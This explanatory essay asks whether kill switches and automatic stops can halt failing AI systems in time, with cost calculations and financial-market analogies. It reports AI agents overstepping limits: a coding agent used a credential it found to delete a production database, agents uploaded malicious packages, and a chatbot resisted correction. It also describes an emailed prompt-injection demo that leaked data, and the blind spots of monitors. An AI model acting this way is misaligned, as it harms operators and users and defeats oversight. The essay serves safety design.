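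The evidence on timing is weak. *Securing the Agentic Workspace*, a white paper from the security vendor Proofpoint, quotes the agent's statement that it "destroyed months of work in seconds". That timing comes from a language model's description of what it did, not from a measurement, though a deletion command can easily run that fast.

The PocketOS deletion, which Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates to 24 April 2026, is better documented. Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent made a single call to Railway, the company hosting the database. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway ran such calls immediately at the time, with no way to undo them.

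The nine seconds Crane reported probably overstate the time available to stop the agent. Railway's computers carried out the deletion once they had accepted the call, so ending the agent one second later would not have prevented it. An operator would have had to act before the agent sent the call, when there was no harmful effect to see.

The one earlier sign was that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole Railway account. A trigger could halt any coding agent that reads a file containing credentials, but agents often have ordinary reasons to read such files. If an agent reads credentials in 1 of every 20 tasks and goes on to delete something vital in 1 of every 100,000, the trigger would interrupt about 5,000 tasks for each disaster it prevented. Few teams would leave it on, so it fails the second condition.

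Whether a deletion can be reversed depends on what copies survive. Early reports described large gaps in PocketOS's data, but Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site in case a data centre fails, even for customers who haven't set up backups.

A stop therefore had to come within nine seconds to prevent the disruption, but not to prevent permanent loss, because another copy existed. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage. No trigger that waited for missing records could have prevented that outage.

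### A fault that goes live for everyone

A trigger can't protect the first users of a faulty release, because the harm to them is immediate, but most of the harm usually comes later. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI later said that the update responsible had been live for about 16 hours.

A rough calculation suggests that an automatic stop could have halted Grok less than two and a half minutes after the update. Suppose Grok posts 1,000 replies a minute, and a program that recognises hate speech flags 0.1% of them in normal operation and 1% after the update. Each reply then carries about 0.014 nats of evidence. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 100 million replies, or one about every ten weeks, the formula for the smallest delay gives roughly 1,300 replies, or about 80 seconds. The total allows another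 minute for the order to reach every server.

About 23 flagged replies would go out in that time, compared with 9,600 in 16 hours. These rates are invented, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten or more, an automatic stop would still prevent most of the harm. The posts were slow enough for a plausible trigger to catch, so xAI either had no trigger or had one that measured something else.

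The second Grok case lasted longer. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, or about 190 a minute. At that rate, a stop after ten minutes would have let through about 1,900 images, less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

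Speed was not the obstacle here either. A trigger requires someone to decide in advance which results are faults, and Grok was producing what its users asked for and the product allowed. A program can count sexualised images, but the count can't trigger a stop until the company decides how many are too many.

No trigger can act in time when a release reaches all users at once and does its full harm to each of them on arrival. The 2024 CrowdStrike update came close to this for machines that were online when it went out. Each of those crashes was a single act, like the PocketOS deletion.

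### Contagion faster than the evidence

A fault that spreads produces more evidence as it grows, because each new case leaves traces too. Suppose a monitor watches all machines together and needs ten machine-minutes of infected activity to be sure, which could be one machine for ten minutes or ten machines for one. If the infection starts on one machine and spreads exponentially, then:

cases at the alarm ≈ 1 + 0.69 × machine-minutes needed ÷ doubling time in minutes

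By the time the alarm sounds, an infection that doubles every 5 minutes will have reached two or three machines. One that doubles every 8.5 seconds, as Slammer did, will have reached about 50 after 48 seconds. Fifty machines out of 75,000 is a small outbreak, so the detector has worked well in both cases.

The slow and fast infections differ in how far they spread while the stop order is travelling to the machines. If the order takes a minute to reach every machine, the slow infection is still on about three machines, but the fast one is on about 6,700. If it takes two minutes, the fast infection has infected every machine. Very fast contagion therefore outruns this stop mainly because the order takes too long to arrive, and a more sensitive detector would help little.

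No AI system is known to have spread anything at that speed. Even Palisade's worst-case projection, a doubling time of just under an hour, would leave time for an automatic stop if the monitor detects the cases and the stop reaches nearly all of them.

### Failures that give no signal

A failure that changes nothing the monitor measures, such as the flattering GPT-4o update, outruns that monitor however slowly it does its harm.

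Some failures become visible only across many cases. One person who becomes more deluded after long conversations with a chatbot might have done so anyway, but several hundred such cases would suggest a fault. The paper *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* warns that rules written for single incidents may miss large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. It suggests grouping related incidents and judging their combined severity.

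Grouping similar complaints makes such a failure detectable, but often late. If one affected person in ten complains, and investigators need 20 similar complaints to accept that there is a pattern, about 200 people will have been harmed by then. A trigger based on these complaints can protect people who would have been affected later, but it can protect any of the first 200 only if investigators accept weaker evidence, which would lead to more false stops.

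### Harm that continues after the source stops

Halting an agent doesn't retrieve data it has already sent out or text it has published. A stop meant to keep something secret has to take effect before the first copy gets beyond the operator's reach.

In a demonstration on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, an attacker emailed a company's AI agent and asked for the contents of one of its data sources. A few seconds later the agent emailed back all of it. But the source held only about ten rows, and the demonstrators put the limit of their method at about 100 rows per round. At five seconds a round, a million customer records would take nearly 14 hours to leak, and a stop after ten minutes would limit the loss to 12,000. A short list of passwords would fit in the first email, so no trigger based on unusual traffic would prevent the leak.

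Claims about the speed of theft need checking because security vendors benefit from alarming figures. TechRadar's *'Every organization has to invest in getting this right'* reported in November 2026 that Proofpoint's chief executive, Sumit Dhawan, had told an audience in London about a recent "cyber heist" that took 27 seconds. The article doesn't name the victim or give a source for the example.

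The most likely source of the figure is CrowdStrike's threat report, where the fastest breakout time is also 27 seconds, though the match doesn't prove a connection. Breakout time covers only an intruder's move to a second machine, so it doesn't show that any data had left by then. Until somebody names the incident, the figure is poor evidence that a real leak took less than half a minute.

Companies have tools meant to stop data from leaking. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* reports an October 2026 survey of more than 430 IT professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance and Jazz, which sells such tools. Only 16% of reported detections led the tool to block the data before it left. According to the survey report, most companies use the tools to find out afterwards what happened. Jazz has an interest in making older products look weak, but the finding fits the cases here, in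 which a way to block something existed but nobody had connected it.

A late stop still has some value for published material, because each further copy can add to the harm. Perez cites a 2016 case in which the UK Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a newspaper even though the story had already appeared abroad and online. The court recognised that further publication could cause further intrusion and distress. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law from May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without consent, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request comes from the person in the picture, possibly long after the image started to circulate.

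Copied data can also survive in a model trained on it. The photo company Everalbum trained a face-recognition model on pictures it had collected without proper consent. Perez points out that an order to delete the pictures would have left the company with the model, so in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete the model as well. An outsider can't easily check that a company has deleted a model, since anyone with access can copy the file.

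### Failures that stops do catch

Runaway loops are the clearest example of a failure that an automatic stop can catch. Each repeated call by the financial firm's accounting agent cost about $3.30. A program that counted the calls for each record and halted the agent at 500 would have stopped it after about two minutes, at a cost of around $1,700 instead of $50,000. False stops would be rare, because an agent that is working properly would hardly ever need 500 calls to reconcile one record.

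The loop was well suited to a trigger because the harm came in small equal steps, each step was itself a sign of the fault, and halting the agent ended the harm. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends routing agents' calls through a gateway, a program that can look for sudden spikes in call rates and unusually large data requests. The count has to come from a gateway or something like it. If the firm had relied on its supplier's daily bill, a spending limit would have tripped long after the money was spent.

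The Grok posts had the first two of these properties and most of the third. The PocketOS deletion had none of them.

### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

Perez provides the largest body of evidence on whether stops happen in practice. The study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without access to the other's answers. Perez wrote the classification rules, settled the hardest disagreements personally and used preset rules for the rest. Removing cases where AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213 incidents.

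| What the coding found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require it | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but somebody would have had to build the technology | 126 |
| No stop was possible even in principle | 0 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%. Companies, courts and regulators stopped it in most of the other 241, and automatic cut-offs inside the system did so in only 32.

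The coders recorded whether a stop was conceivable, not whether it would have come in time, so the zero in the last row doesn't show that every AI failure is slow enough to stop. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras didn't distinguish from a bright sky, and the driver died. None of the car's triggers stopped it in time. Perez counts the crash as missing technology, because better hazard detection would have had to be invented.

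The 80% doesn't measure speed either. It includes both that crash, which was over in moments, and COMPAS, a program that American courts used for years to predict reoffending despite documented errors and racial bias. The rules also count a system as unstopped if its operator withdrew it only after the harm was complete. To learn how many failures were too fast to stop, coders would have to record the time from onset to completed harm for each incident, where the reports give it.

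The breakdown by type of system is more useful for understanding AI agents, though Perez calls it exploratory. Among systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, there were 35 incidents where a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of them the missing element was technology. This fits the argument that existing triggers are too slow or in the wrong place for such systems. But only six of the 30 incidents involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots.

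Autonomous systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for ordinary tools. Perez leaves open whether this is because people watch autonomous systems more warily or because the systems are more dangerous.

#### Limits of the coding

The feasibility codes are the least reliable of the main results. The two models agreed on them in 60% of incidents, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five. Two models can therefore make the same mistake, but a deliberately difficult sample can't give the error rate for the whole set.

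One rule with a large effect on the results assigns harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, to the row for missing authority, because there is no duty to take the content down. Claude cited this rule in its stated reasons for 331 of the 506 incidents. Perez acknowledges that the rule was also applied to an incident involving Grok's posts on X. Since xAI runs Grok and needed nobody's permission to switch it off, "available, but nobody used it" would describe that case better.

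Perez classes only two incidents as a system resisting a stop, and one is another Grok incident, from 2025. The chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers and, in Perez's words, "resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it". The delay in correcting it was a long actuation latency. The record would look the same if the first corrections had been badly made.

The database is also a list of failures. A breaker that trips in the first second and prevents all harm rarely makes the news, so the figure of 32 in 1,213 probably greatly understates how common successful automatic stops are.

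### The objection that a check before the act beats any speed

The conclusions so far apply to triggers that fire only after an action has had a detectable effect. An operator can instead place the trigger between an agent's request and its execution. The speed of the action then no longer matters, because the agent has to wait for an answer before the action can run.

ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish trade article, presents the security company Check Point's view that a kill switch should be a last resort. Check Point proposes comparing each planned action with the agent's original task, blocking dangerous actions and offering a safe alternative. In its own laboratory experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. Check Point has a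 commercial interest in these results because it sells security products. It still wants an immediate automatic stop for an agent that an attacker has taken over, because people can't react at machine speed.

The objection is correct for PocketOS. Railway now delays every deletion ordered through this route by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions ordered through its web dashboard, and the customer can cancel during that time. If the same agent made the same call now, even a person who checked the system once a day could prevent the loss. Whether a failure outruns any trigger therefore depends on where the trigger is placed as well as on the failure itself.

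Moving the trigger ahead of the action means the stop no longer has to be fast, but it has to recognise the fault from a single request. A monitor that watches effects can collect weak evidence from hundreds of actions before it triggers a stop. A check must judge each action as it comes, so an operator who wants few false stops can only block actions that are strong evidence of a fault on their own. Deleting a live database is strong evidence, but paying a refund that looks like every other refund is not, unless the check has its own copy of the policy.

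A check also covers only the operations to which somebody has applied it. In a thread on Railway's help forum titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer described running a command in a live database that erases a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received, but was told that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a storage volume and this command, which an agent could also run, had left the volume in place.

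Some harmful sequences consist of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it to some users after adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Such monitoring can detect a harmful sequence only after part of it has happened, so a stop may still come too late.

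A check before the act therefore removes the fastest class of failure from the list if the act is easy to recognise and passes through a point the operator controls. It does little against failures that nobody foresaw or that give no signal. The table shows whether a trigger that monitors effects could act in time, and what a check or delay before the act would change. Its times are rough figures from the cases and calculations above.

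| Class of failure | Available time | Minimum stop time | Verdict for a trigger that watches effects | With a check or delay before the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a database | Seconds, or none once the agent has sent the command | Longer than the act itself | Outrun | Preventable if the act is recognisable |
| Faulty model or update live for all users | None for the first users, hours or days for the rest | A few minutes if the fault is easy to see | First users harmed, most later harm preventable | Preventable if tests cover the fault |
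| Contagion at Slammer's speed | About two minutes | About 50 seconds to detect, plus the time to reach every machine | Outrun unless the order arrives everywhere in about a minute | Preventable on the routes that the check covers |
| Contagion at the speed of AI worms tested so far | Hours | Minutes, if the monitor recognises the cases | Preventable, but missed cases can restart it | Preventable on the routes that the check covers |
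| Failure with no signal | Any length | No limit | Outrun at any speed | No help unless the check measures something new |
| Copied data or published content | Seconds until the first copy leaves | Seconds to minutes | First copies lost, later ones preventable | Preventable if the material is recognisable |
| Runaway spending loop | Minutes to hours | About two minutes with a limit on calls | Preventable, apart from a small first loss | Preventable with a fixed budget |

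## The costs of faster stops, and ways to slow the failure instead

An operator can nearly always speed up a stop by making its trigger more sensitive. But this also halts healthy systems more often, and each false stop interrupts useful work or does damage. Past some point, the false stops do more harm than the faster stops prevent, and slowing the failure becomes the better option.

### What the fastest trigger costs

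The comparison needs only two terms:

yearly cost = false stops × cost of each + faults × harm each does before the alarm

Suppose the order agent whose error rate rises from 1% to 5% processes one order a second all year and develops this fault ten times. Each extra wrong order costs $25, so the fault costs an average of $1 a second. A false stop costs $500 in delayed orders and staff time. The table uses the earlier formula for the smallest delay and leaves out harm after the alarm because it is the same for every trigger.

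| Average orders between false stops | False stops a year | Their cost | Delay before the alarm | Harm from ten faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,500 | $15.8 million | 167 seconds | $1,670 | $15.8 million |
| 1 million | 32 | $15,800 | 335 seconds | $3,350 | $19,100 |
| 100 million | 0.3 | $160 | 446 seconds | $4,460 | $4,620 |
| 10 billion | 0.003 | $2 | 558 seconds | $5,580 | $5,580 |

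The fastest trigger saves less than $3,000 a year in harm compared with the cheapest one, and costs millions in false stops. The cheapest setting depends heavily on how fast a faulty agent loses money. Here it allows about one false stop every two years, but if a faulty agent lost $1,000 a second, it would allow one about every 18 hours. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* reaches a similar view without calculating costs, and reserves circuit breakers and hard stops for the most serious faults, where halting at once matters more than the disruption.

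The comparison assumes that people leave the trigger on. According to ETN, Check Point warns that they may not, because users look for ways around security tools that interrupt their work too readily. A bypassed trigger gives no protection, so false stops probably do more harm than the table shows.

A trigger can also become more sensitive without anybody intending it. American exchanges first set their market-wide halts at a fixed number of points on the Dow Jones index. The first threshold, 250 points, was then about 12% of the index, but a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises. The halts first tripped on 27 October 1997, in a decline the SEC considered too small to truly test them. The exchanges then switched to percentages. An AI operator who sets a limit of 50 errors an hour will have the same problem when traffic grows.

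### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Another way to make a sensitive trigger practical is to make each stop less disruptive, as a Chicago futures exchange had done before the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, American share prices plunged and recovered within about 20 minutes. The UK Government's *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes* reports that more than 300 securities traded at prices that had fallen by 60% or more.

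The E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index, trades on the CME exchange. Five days after the crash, CME's chairman gave Congress a first-hand account in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second. Many traders leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. CME's system pauses trading when these instructions would move the E-mini's price by more than six points. It paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the decline had ended, and the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

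The official investigation supports CME's account of the sequence of events. Drum (2010) quotes its finding that selling pressure eased and interest in buying increased during the pause. Slides from the SEC (2010) also show the rebound starting at the pause. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Duffy mentions that renewed buying by several firms absorbed the last sales at about the same moment, so prices might have recovered anyway. CME also had an interest in crediting its own system. But a five-second pause disrupts trading so little that it would be worth having even if it helped only occasionally.

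The market-wide halts did not trigger that day because the Dow fell by just under 10%, and at that hour only a 20% fall would have triggered them. Individual shares had no equivalent of CME's pause, and some kept falling for minutes after the E-mini had started to recover. A stop that covers one route can also push the harm onto another. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but according to Duffy, orders then went to electronic markets with fewer buyers, and some prices fell further.

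Regulators responded to the May 2010 flash crash with a halt for single stocks, which stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). On 29 June, a single Citigroup trade at $3.31 triggered the halt while the shares were trading at around $3.80. The exchange later cancelled the trade. Fortune (2010) considered the halt a success because Citigroup's shares ended the day down only 5%. It could equally be called a very disruptive way to handle one bad trade, since everyone else had to stop trading the stock too.

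A later rule separates the two problems. IFLR's *PRIMER* explains that trades outside a set price band can't take place, and that a five-minute halt follows only if trading doesn't resume within the band in 15 seconds. The exchange can wait those 15 seconds because the band is already blocking the harmful trades. The rule had mixed results. SEC economists who studied it recorded many pauses in one of the two groups of securities it covers, and their data suggested no reduction in clearly erroneous trades.

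### A stop that may have hastened the fall

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large companies suspended trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on 7 January, when it hit the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the breaker that evening.

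The commission's explanation was a "magnet effect". As the index approached the threshold, some investors sold early in case they could not sell later, and their selling pushed the index to the threshold sooner. The stop had shortened the available time in the timing condition.

That explanation is plausible, but two days of trading can't establish it. Chinese investors were already worried about the economy and a weakening currency, and people who expect a fall will sell quickly with or without a breaker. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably made things worse. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the market for the day, whereas the American thresholds of 7% and 13% are six points apart.

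The effect depends on people knowing the threshold and being able to act before the stop triggers. An AI company could see a mild version if customers noticed that a shared usage limit was close and submitted all their remaining jobs at once.

### When the stopping action does the damage

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise said in its recall report to the American road safety regulator that its collision software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which caused the car to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still.

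Pulling over is normally sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Here it was harmful because the software had misidentified what happened, and pulling over faster would have injured the woman sooner. A designer therefore has to consider what a stopping action will do if the diagnosis is wrong. After a collision, staying still until someone has checked under the car blocks traffic, but it is safer for more of the errors the software could make.

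A stop can also leave a software agent's work unfinished. Check Point's examples include a software migration, in which a company moves its programs or data to a new system. A database halted halfway through may be unusable in both its old and new forms. The operator can reduce this risk by letting the agent finish or undo its current step before it stops. If a step takes up to 30 seconds, actuation latency can increase by as much as 30 seconds, which is acceptable for a migration but not for an agent that is sending out customer records.

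### Stopping a whole AI system

A broader stop also costs more. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each producing work worth $5 a minute, and one develops a fault that costs $100 a minute. If staff need 12 minutes to find the faulty agent, pausing all 200 until then prevents $1,200 of harm but loses about $11,900 of work from the other 199. Pausing them all would make sense only if the fault might do something much worse.

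TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the data company ThoughtSpot, argues that because large organisations combine thousands of models, agents and outside services, shutting them all down when one agent misbehaves would do more damage than the incident. The author recommends revoking that agent's credentials and leaving the rest of the business running. This requires an up-to-date map of what each agent can access.

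*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a kill switch as a way to rapidly shut down processes "believed to be contributing" to a harmful event. It describes possible switches for each layer of the technology behind an AI service. Shutting down a whole system goes further, because it also halts processes that nobody believes to be harmful. In NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, CSET's director, Helen Toner, warns against expecting too much of any one switch. She says that emergency shutdowns at different layers can deal with some problems, but that some AI systems will run on computers outside American control.

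A stop can also be broader than intended. The June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models cut off everyone. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that users in Britain lost access without warning. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has no coherent legal standard for using this power. Whether or not the order was justified, a way to check users' nationality would have made the stop much narrower.

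### Checks and holding periods

A check that must finish before an action starts works however fast the system acts. Checking purchase dates before payment would have blocked all 94 of the online shop's wrong refunds. A check that takes a fifth of a second would make no difference to a customer waiting for a refund, but it would slow an agent that performs ten actions a second, one after another, to about three a second.

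CME rejects orders priced far from the market and orders for more than 2,000 E-mini contracts. CME Group (2010) reported that one investor still sold 75,000 contracts through many small orders on the day of the Flash Crash. CME considered these sales legitimate, but they show that a limit on each action doesn't limit the total.

A holding period adds directly to the available time. If the shop held every refund for two hours, the first wrong one would leave at 11:04 instead of 09:04. The agent stopped at 09:51, so staff would have 73 minutes to cancel all 94 payments. Doing so would cut the loss from $4,700 to nothing, but every customer with a valid claim would wait two hours longer.

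A holding period only helps if somebody notices the fault before it ends. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would not help a customer who discovers a deletion after a week. Holding is also a poor choice for actions that lose their value quickly, such as blocking a stolen bank card.

### Rate and spending limits

A rate limit reduces the propagation speed, so a given amount of harm takes longer to build up. The shop's agent paid out $100 a minute in wrong refunds. With a cap of $20 a minute on all refunds, it would have lost at most $940 by the time it stopped. The shop's 51-minute stop, which was too slow to keep the loss under $1,000 without the cap, would then be fast enough. However, customers would have to queue on days with many valid refunds, for example after a product recall.

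When an agent is slowed, evidence that it is failing also builds up more slowly. The shop's monitor adds up refunds every half hour. Under the cap, it would find at most $600 at 09:30, which might be below its alarm limit. Detection would then take longer, which could undo some of the cap's benefit. Reaching the cap should therefore trigger an alarm by itself, which could happen within minutes of the first wrong refund.

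A total budget is a stronger limit, because it caps the loss however late the stop comes. With a budget of $2,000 per task, the looping accounting agent could not have run up a $50,000 bill. But someone would have to approve more money whenever a legitimate task needed it.

The limit should be a fixed amount, not a share of something the failure can increase. In the Flash Crash, the program that sold the 75,000 contracts aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, rapid trading by other firms raised the volume, and the program sold more aggressively in response. CME disputes how much this mattered, saying the investor using the program made less than 5% of sales in the steepest part of the fall and sold more than half of the contracts while prices were recovering. Even if CME is right, a limit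 that loosens when trading becomes frantic is a poor safeguard.

Limits also have to apply to the combined activity of everyone who could take part. According to TechRadar, more than 2,000 malicious packages were uploaded in May 2026 to RubyGems, a public code library, and researchers attributed the uploads to a group of OpenAI agents. With a limit of 20 uploads an hour per account, 2,000 uploads would take one account 100 hours, but agents with 50 accounts could finish in two hours.

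### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first. If a service answers 6,000 requests a minute and a faulty version gets 1% of them, 1,800 requests go to that version in 30 minutes, compared with 180,000 if it had been released to everyone.

Most of this saving comes after the alarm. Suppose the new version raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. The monitor needs about 335 requests to detect the increase, and the operator then takes 20 minutes to withdraw the version.

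| | Released to everyone | Released to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the fault | 3 seconds | 5.6 minutes |
| Requests affected before the alarm | 335 | 335 |
| Requests affected after the alarm | 120,000 | 1,200 |
| Extra errors in total | About 4,800 | About 60 |

A failure in the smaller release takes a hundred times longer to detect, but it does no more harm in that time, because the monitor needs the same number of requests to detect it. It does far less harm while people decide what to do and carry out the stop. A company that decides slowly therefore gains more from staged release than one with an instant automatic stop.

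The first 1% of users must generate enough requests to reveal a fault before the company moves to the next stage. If the fault raised the error rate only to 2%, the monitor would need about 3,530 requests, or 59 minutes at this stage. After 30 minutes the company would probably see nothing wrong and release the fault to everyone. A service with a tenth of the traffic would need 56 minutes to detect even the larger fault, so it could wait longer or start with 10% of its users. The monitor must also score the new version separately, because the overall error rate would dilute the fault a hundredfold.

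Releasing an update to 1% of machines first can limit the damage from faults that appear at once. The CrowdStrike update crashed machines immediately, so a first stage of 1% would have affected roughly 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Other faults get through the first stage because the first group differs from the rest, or because the harm appears slowly, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. Faults that spread between systems don't stay within the first 1%.

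Holding each update at 1% of users for an hour and then at 10% for another hour delays its full release by two hours, even when the update is good. If the update fixes a security flaw, 99% of users remain exposed for the first hour, so companies sometimes have reason to skip a stage.

### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit how much harm is possible. If an agent can't delete a database, the stop doesn't have to be fast enough to prevent a deletion. Permissions can also reduce the rate at which contagious faults spread between agents. In the earlier example, where each faulty agent infected another every 10 minutes and monitoring missed one in ten faulty agents for a day, each case produced about 15 new ones on average.

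Suppose the agents had been spreading the fault through 200 shared folders, and the operator now gives each one access to only ten. If the folders are equally busy, the passing rate falls to one infection every 200 minutes:

0.9 × (8 ÷ 200) + 0.1 × (1,440 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.76

Each case now leads to fewer than one new case, so the outbreak dies out even though monitoring is still as slow and incomplete as before. In practice, a few folders usually get most of the use, and the benefit would be smaller if every agent still needed them.

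The security specialists quoted by IT Brew recommend giving each agent its own identity and permissions specific to its task. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular also recommends credentials that expire, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". But an agent with narrow permissions can't deal with anything unexpected. If one task in 20 needs extra access and each request takes a person ten minutes, 1,000 tasks a week would require more than eight hours of approvals. Staff may then start granting broad access to save time.

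### Reversible actions

An operator who can undo an action has much longer to prevent permanent harm. If deleted data moves to a store that keeps it for 30 days, the operator has 30 days to prevent permanent loss instead of a few seconds. A weekly check by a person would then be fast enough. The agent must not have permission to empty that store, or it could delete the data permanently before anyone checks.

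Even when deleted data can be recovered, customers can't use the missing records until somebody restores them, as happened at PocketOS. Keeping deleted data also takes up storage and may conflict with a duty to erase personal information promptly. Restoring an old copy can lose recent work. If the last copy was made at midnight and the deletion happens at noon, the company must find another record of the morning's bookings.

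Exchanges reversed part of the Flash Crash by cancelling nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PlanSponsor's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. A seller who had received a penny for a valuable share got it back, but a buyer who had already resold the share could be left worse off. CME asked for uniform rules, set in advance, on which trades exchanges may cancel. AI operators who offer reversals also need such rules, because other people will rely on an action as soon as it appears complete.

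### Should the stop come last?

Check Point and the TechRadar author give emergency stops lower priority than permissions, isolation and checks. Their reasons are strong for fast failures, since prevention doesn't depend on detecting a failure in time. The TechRadar author also argues that no shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents at Anthropic or the RubyGems uploads. That is fair for the first malicious package, but a stop after the tenth could have prevented most of the other 2,000.

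An opinion article in CyberScoop opposes a legal requirement for kill switches, comparing them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption with built-in government access. It argues that a mandatory shutdown mechanism could create new weaknesses across many systems. An attacker who gained control of the mechanism could halt healthy services. The article instead favors compulsory security testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability. The danger is real but depends on the design, since a switch that a company operates inside its own network exposes much less than one that an outside authority can operate remotely.

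Supporters of stops reply that prevention fails. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, compares his company's new kill switch for agents to airbags, which carmakers fit even though they design cars not to crash. He has a product to sell, but OpenAI's experience supports the point. Its isolation failed in May, July and September 2026, each time through a route that staff had not closed. An operator can use a general stop against failures that permissions and checks don't cover because nobody foresaw them. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security takes the middle position that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself, but would set an emergency baseline for developers to meet.

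Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga, also quoted by Cybernews, agrees with Kurtz that brakes are useful but warns that a kill switch works only if a team first detects the harmful behaviour. He says the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Axios reports that Anthropic is likewise focusing more on whether its AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different failures in mind. Only prevention protects against a nine-second deletion, while a stop is the main protection against a slow failure that gets past every check. Operators can keep the stop as a last resort and still treat it as indispensable, but if they rarely use it, they learn little about whether it works. OpenAI found out on the day it needed its automatic stop that the stop didn't work. Better safeguards elsewhere mean the stop is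 used less often, so operators have to rely more on drills to test it.
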